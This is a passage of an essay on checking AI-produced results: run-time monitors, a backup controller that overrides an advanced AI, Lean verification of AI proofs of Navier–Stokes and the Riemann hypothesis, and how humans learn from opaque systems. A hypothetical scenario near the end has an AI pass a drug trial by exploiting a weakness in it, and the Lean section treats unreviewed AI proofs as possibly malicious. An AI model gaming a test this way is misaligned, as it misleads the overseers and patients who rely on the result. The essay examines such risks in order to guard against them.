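Suppose the dam's monitor measures an inflow of 0.5 metres an hour, above the model's limit of 0.3, so the original guarantee no longer applies. If the water is already at 9.3 metres and the gates release only 0.3 metres an hour, the level rises by 0.2 metres an hour and reaches 10 metres after three and a half hours. That is probably long enough to open an emergency spillway, which could prevent an overflow.

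A monitor can also make up for a rough model. One example in the response is a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in simulation. The contact between the ball and the bat's soft rubber was the hardest part to model, so the developers represented it with three extra springs. This was good enough for the robot to beat most people, although nobody had proved how large the error could be. In a system where errors were dangerous, a monitor could detect when the system stopped behaving like the simulation.

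The response also describes a design that needs only short proofs. An advanced AI controls the system as long as a simple backup controller could still bring the system back to safety. The verifier looks only two steps ahead, and the backup takes over if the AI is about to move the system beyond recovery. Engineers do not have to prove anything about the AI's behaviour over a whole year, but they still depend on the world model all year because it determines which states are recoverable. In the formula, ε would then cover only the errors that the monitor misses or that develop too quickly for the backup.

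Run-time checks and Schneider's case for black-box predictions both depend on people finding out quickly when a model is wrong. The dam's operators have hours to react. If an AI designed a scheme to cool the climate, decades might pass before measurements contradicted its world model, and by then the damage might be permanent. A monitor also has to measure the right quantity. The two groundwater models predict identical water levels, so a monitor that measured only those levels would not detect the error in the model that predicts slower water movement, even if contaminated water reached the stream in half the predicted time.

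## Do people still understand results that only a machine has checked?

A correct proof in pure mathematics settles whether a theorem is true, because the theorem does not depend on any measurement, whereas a proof about a dam depends on assumptions about the river that may be wrong. Mathematics is therefore the clearest place to see what is left for people to do when an opaque AI finds a proof and a machine checks it. In the autumn of 2026, AI systems solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics this way, and at first nobody could fully explain the proofs.

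### How Lean checks an untrusted proof

Lean uses the same formal language for theorems and their proofs. A human or AI writing a proof can use automated helpers that fill in many steps at once. Lean turns the proof into a long chain of elementary steps, and its core program, the kernel, checks each one. As with a Lyapunov function, nobody has to follow how the AI found the proof, because the kernel checks the proof itself.

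People can skip the proof, but they have to read the statement of the theorem, the definitions of its terms and the list of axioms behind it. Most mathematics in Lean relies on three standard axioms, one of which is the axiom of choice, but an author can add others. Someone could declare the Riemann hypothesis an axiom and then "prove" it in one line, which the kernel would accept. Lean has a command that lists every axiom a theorem depends on, so readers can spot such an addition. The list also shows whether the author has left a gap, which Lean users mark with the word "sorry".

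The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as potentially malicious, because they might exploit a bug or mislead the reader. It recommends checking them with a tool called Comparator. A person writes the intended statement in a separate file, using only trusted definitions, and Comparator checks that the AI's code proves exactly that statement from the permitted axioms. This caution is reasonable because Lean has had a soundness bug, a type of bug that can let a checker accept a false proof. Mathematicians therefore also run important proofs through several independently written kernels.

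### Proofs of the wrong statement

Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2. Suppose somebody asks an AI to settle this in Lean and writes "natural numbers" for a, b and c. Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the AI could return a certified proof that the theorem is false, as Klowden and Tao (2026) point out in *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI*. The kernel would correctly accept the proof, but it would be about a different statement from the one the person meant.

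The same can happen with a scientific model. With steps of five days, the simple epidemic program gave a negative number of susceptible people. Suppose an agent counts people with Lean's natural numbers and proves that the number of susceptible people never falls below zero. Lean accepts the proof for steps of any length because its subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 is 0. If three people are susceptible and the formula gives five new infections, the susceptible group shrinks by three while the infected group grows by five. The program has added two people to the population, and anyone relying on the theorem would miss the fault it was supposed to rule out.

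A mistake in the statement of a theorem is more dangerous when it makes the theorem too easy than when it makes it false, because the proof succeeds. If the theorem is false, people usually notice because every attempt to prove it fails.

### Navier–Stokes and the 722 papers

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI released the proof about the Navier–Stokes equation that prompted Schneider's essay. It shows that stirring a fluid smoothly in just the right way can take it from rest to infinite speed at some point within a finite time, while its total energy stays finite. According to Schneider, about 10,000 AI agents explored different approaches in parallel, and the proof then passed Lean's check. The proof does not cover an unstirred fluid. It also matters little for physics, because the equation no longer describes a real fluid once the energy concentrates at very small scales.

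Mathematicians understood what the theorem says much better than why it is true. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (October 2026), Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues wrote that there was little doubt about the result, although the proof in ordinary language was mostly incomprehensible. Few people could have been convinced by reading that proof, so the main reason to believe the theorem was that Lean had checked it.

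In October, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers at once. About 45 per cent came with Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a formal mathematics blog. OpenAI has since withdrawn three papers, none of which had been formalised, because of a sign error. Lean would have rejected a proof that depended on a wrong sign, so the withdrawals support formalising more papers.

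However, Lean has not necessarily checked the main result of every paper that comes with Lean code. By Xena's count, 290 of the theorems had Lean code, and for about 38 of these the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper announces a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a lesser result from the same paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered everything. Avigad and colleagues also found that many of the written proofs differ from the formal ones, sometimes significantly, and that most are impenetrable. If the two versions differ, a reader who works through the paper is studying an argument that Lean has not checked. In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) describes checking all of the formal proofs on his own computer without understanding any of them.

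AI can also produce mathematics that people can follow. Avigad and colleagues praise OpenAI's work on a problem about distances between points and Anthropic's work on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, because other mathematicians later built on both. *Mathematics in the age of AI* (Tao, 2026) describes a test of four AI systems on ten unpublished research problems. Referees judged the correctness and the writing. For seven of the problems, at least one system produced a solution that needed at most minor revisions.

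### The Riemann hypothesis

The zeta function encodes the prime numbers. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed that all of its zeros lie on a single line, apart from some well-understood exceptions. If so, the number of primes up to any limit stays as close as possible to its expected value. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. He published it as 175,187 files of Lean code, with about 17 million lines in total and no accompanying paper. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) reports that volunteers found no comments in the files.

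One day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), declared full confidence in the proof. The statement was already part of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and experts had vetted it carefully. In ordinary notation it says:

if ζ(s) = 0, s ≠ 1 and s is not −2, −4, −6, …, then the real part of s is ½.

The negative even numbers are the known exceptions, and the function has no finite value at s = 1. Dozens of people compiled the code, and two separate tools confirmed that the code proves exactly this statement. Several checkers written in different programming languages accepted the proof. Two of these checkers come with a formal proof that they never accept a false proof.

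Maier reports another check, which tests the definition of the zeta function as well. By combining the new proof with earlier formal work, volunteers derived Robin's inequality,

σ(n) < e^γ n ln(ln n) for every n > 5040,

where σ(n) is the sum of the numbers that divide n and γ is a constant of about 0.577. This is known to be equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis but does not mention the zeta function. A reader who doubts Mathlib's definition of that function can check this much simpler statement instead.

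People were slower to understand the proof. Alpöge wrote that he had not yet mastered large parts of the argument. He also said that a written version ran to more than 250,000 pages, but *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that this was a joke and that the real length was about 60,000. Maier reports that on 22 November nobody could explain the proof from beginning to end. McBurnett quotes Kevin Buzzard, a leading expert on Lean, as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

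The outline of the proof was clear fairly soon. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated guide, divides it into one hard estimate and two familiar steps. The estimate says that certain sums over the primes up to x do not rise much above √x over long ranges of x. A zero to the right of Riemann's line would push the sums higher than that, so there is none. A known symmetry of the zeta function then rules out zeros to the left. The hard part is to see why the estimate holds, because the proof uses a chain of about √x theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. For primes up to a million, the chain has about 1,000 lifts.

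On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a version of the proof with about 76,000 lines. A careful reader covering 200 lines an hour would need more than 40 working years to read the original and about ten weeks to read the new version. The new version passed all the checks that Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*.

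Rubinstein also wrote a 265-page guide to the original proof with the help of three AI systems. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality and reduces that inequality to 13 assumptions, none of which it fully proves. Holtz (2026), in *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*, gave a much shorter derivation on 2 December but left out one bound from number theory. Both accounts leave gaps in the part of the proof that is hardest to understand. Mathematicians are keen to fill them, and hundreds crowded into a lecture on the proof in Cambridge on 1 December, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*.

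### What proofs are for

In 1979 the computer scientists Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process. Mathematicians read the proof, discuss it, simplify it, teach it and use the result elsewhere, which brings mistakes to light. The three saw little reason to trust formal proofs about programs, because these are so long and dull that nobody would do any of this. They were right that nobody would read such proofs, but a theorem that several independent proof-checking kernels have accepted is now probably more reliable than one that only human referees have checked. Klowden and Tao note that mistakes are common in published mathematics and that experts often judge a long argument by its "smell", an impression formed before they check the steps.

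The mathematician William Thurston argued in 1994 that mathematicians succeed when they help people understand mathematics and think about it more clearly, however many theorems they prove. Early in his career, he proved results about foliations, which divide a space into layers, so quickly that other people left the field. His papers had not explained enough of his way of thinking for others to join in. When he moved to another field, he put more effort into sharing his ideas, and more people took part. AI companies that release hundreds of proofs at once could drive people away from many fields at the same time.

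Tao argues that because of AI, solving open problems is no longer a good proxy for the other goals of mathematics. Before AI, people rarely solved a hard problem without developing ideas that others could use. He divides the work into five stages: finding a proof, verifying it, explaining it, getting other mathematicians to absorb it, and working it into the standard theory of the field. AI speeds up the first two so much that proofs will accumulate faster than they can go through the other three. Tao considers the last stage the most valuable, partly because AI systems themselves learned from theories that people had organized over centuries.

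*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) gives a historical example. In the 1820s Niels Henrik Abel proved that no general formula using only arithmetic and roots solves equations of the fifth degree. Mathematicians have largely forgotten his proof, but the theory Évariste Galois developed soon afterwards explains which equations have such a formula, and it transformed algebra.

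Some philosophers want to reserve the word "proof" for arguments that people can understand. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that an intelligible proof lets mathematicians see for themselves that a theorem is true. If only a machine can follow the proof, they have to trust the machine. This is a real loss, but calling the triumph "empty" goes too far. Thousands of published results assume the Riemann hypothesis, and the new proof establishes all of those that rest on no other unproven assumption. A mathematician who wants to use one of them only has to know that the hypothesis is true.

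The case for valuing correct answers alone seems even stronger when lives are at stake. Tao raised this issue in an October lecture at Caltech, which he introduces in *Math 2.0* (2026). According to Hullman, the cancer treatment in Tao's thought experiment has both a formal certificate of correctness and a successful phase 3 trial. Critics replied that a patient with advanced cancer would obviously take the treatment.

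Hullman thinks defenders of understanding lose this argument if they treat understanding as a mental state that is nice to have. She worries about what happens when something goes wrong. The AI might have passed the trial by exploiting a weakness in it. Suppose the trial lasted two years and the drug damages the heart after five. Somebody who knew how the drug worked might have thought to examine the heart. A dying patient would still be right to take the drug, but doctors would have good reason to find out how it works before giving it to people with many years to live.

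It is safer for mathematicians to rely on a proof they don't understand than for doctors to rely on a drug they don't understand, because a correct theorem has no side effects. But mathematicians often want the ideas in a proof more than the answer, while patients mainly want a drug to work.

Physicists are in between. In 2022 the physicist Mario Krenn and colleagues imagined an oracle that correctly predicts the result of every particle-physics experiment. They warned that it would not satisfy scientists, who would also want to know how it made its predictions. On their account, one sign of understanding is that a scientist can tell roughly what will happen in a new situation without doing the full calculation. In 2025 Krenn and other colleagues published 50 designs for gravitational-wave detectors that an algorithm had found and that did better in simulations than the best human designs.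 Krenn said that people's task was now to understand what the machine had done. If physicists know why a design works, they can also judge whether it depends on a flaw in the simulation.

### Teaching people what a machine has learned

Chess provides some of the best evidence that experts can learn from an opaque system. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program trained by playing against itself, plays far better than any human. In a study published in 2025, Lisa Schut and colleagues tried to extract ideas from its neural network and teach them to four grandmasters.

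The network turns each chess position into a long list of numbers, z. The researchers took positions where AlphaZero preferred one line of play to another. They then looked for a list of weights v, most of them zero, such that

v · z(preferred line) ≥ v · z(rejected line)

at every move they compared. Such a v represents something that the preferred lines have more of, which the researchers call a concept. They kept only concepts that helped an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero to choose better moves and that were not already typical of human games.

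The grandmasters first looked for the best move in positions that illustrated a few of these concepts. The researchers then showed them AlphaZero's solutions, without any explanation in words, and tested them on new positions with the same concepts. Three players had 12 positions in each round and the fourth had 16. Together they found AlphaZero's move in 13 of 52 positions before seeing the solutions and in 24 of 52 new positions afterwards. All four improved, by 6 to 42 percentage points.

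The study was small, and the smallest gain came from a single extra position. There was also no control group, so some of the improvement could have come from practice with this kind of puzzle. A grandmaster could also have learned to imitate the kinds of moves AlphaZero plays without understanding the reasons for them. But the result suggests that people can learn something from a system that cannot explain its output.

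For mathematics, AI systems can at least write explanations in words. The biologist Casey Dunn had the language model Claude Fable 5.2 write an interactive introduction to the Riemann hypothesis, *The Riemann Hypothesis, drawn* (Dunn, 2026). It begins with a sum that readers can do by hand, and only one of its eight chapters is about the proof. Tao finds that AI-written proofs often dwell on trivial steps and hurry past the new ideas. He also warns that writing can be too smooth. Human authors tend to leave signs of the steps they struggled with, such as an apology or an unusually careful argument, and these show the reader where to slow down.

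Formal code alone is usually a poor way to pass on ideas. In February 2026 the company Math, Inc. used AI to formalise a famous result about packing spheres, which a team of mathematicians was already formalising. According to Avigad and colleagues, the team threw away the AI's code because cleaning it up was more trouble than starting again. The team still used AI for its own version.

Good explanations take time to write, but mathematicians have mostly rewarded new proofs. In *If math is more than proof*, Sanderson (2026) proposes giving academic credit for "motivated explanations" as well. Universities would need a way to judge them, since a proof checker cannot check whether an explanation conveys the main idea. They could test whether readers can solve related problems that they could not solve before, using the design of the chess study with a control group added.

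### Reviewing what the machine has proved

As AI produces more proofs, more of the checking people do will be reading statements and definitions. The Riemann hypothesis was an easy case because Mathlib already contained a short, well-checked statement of it. By contrast, a draft of the Hodge conjecture's statement alone depends on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib, according to Xena.

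The company Axiom recently used AI to formalise the classification of finite simple groups, a list of the basic building blocks of all finite symmetries. The file with the statement relies on more than 250,000 lines of AI-generated code, of which about 5,600 contain the definitions that matter. These include the definitions of the sporadic groups, 26 exceptions that fit no general pattern. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked those definitions carefully.

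Xena describes the proof as by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right. If Axiom's code described one of the sporadic groups wrongly, the list would probably lack a group that exists, so the theorem would be false and nobody could prove it. But the proof would still succeed if a definition were so loose that it covered every finite simple group, because the theorem would then be trivially true. People therefore still need to read the 5,600 lines, which would take 28 hours at 200 lines an hour. That is quite feasible if an expert is willing to do it.

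Comparator cannot do this job, because it only confirms that the code proves the statement somebody wrote down. Other tools make the reading easier. Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers* shows the statements in a paper next to their Lean versions and lets readers click through to the definitions. According to the site, people still have to verify whether the two versions match. The Topos Institute (2026), which does research on mathematics and computing, lists this question first among four challenges for translating mathematics into formal language at scale. Simple test theorems, like those for the epidemic model, would also help.

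Reviewing a scientific model takes knowledge of its subject as well as skill in Lean. If an agent confused infections with reported cases, as in the linked epidemic and hospital models, only someone who knows the disease would be likely to notice.
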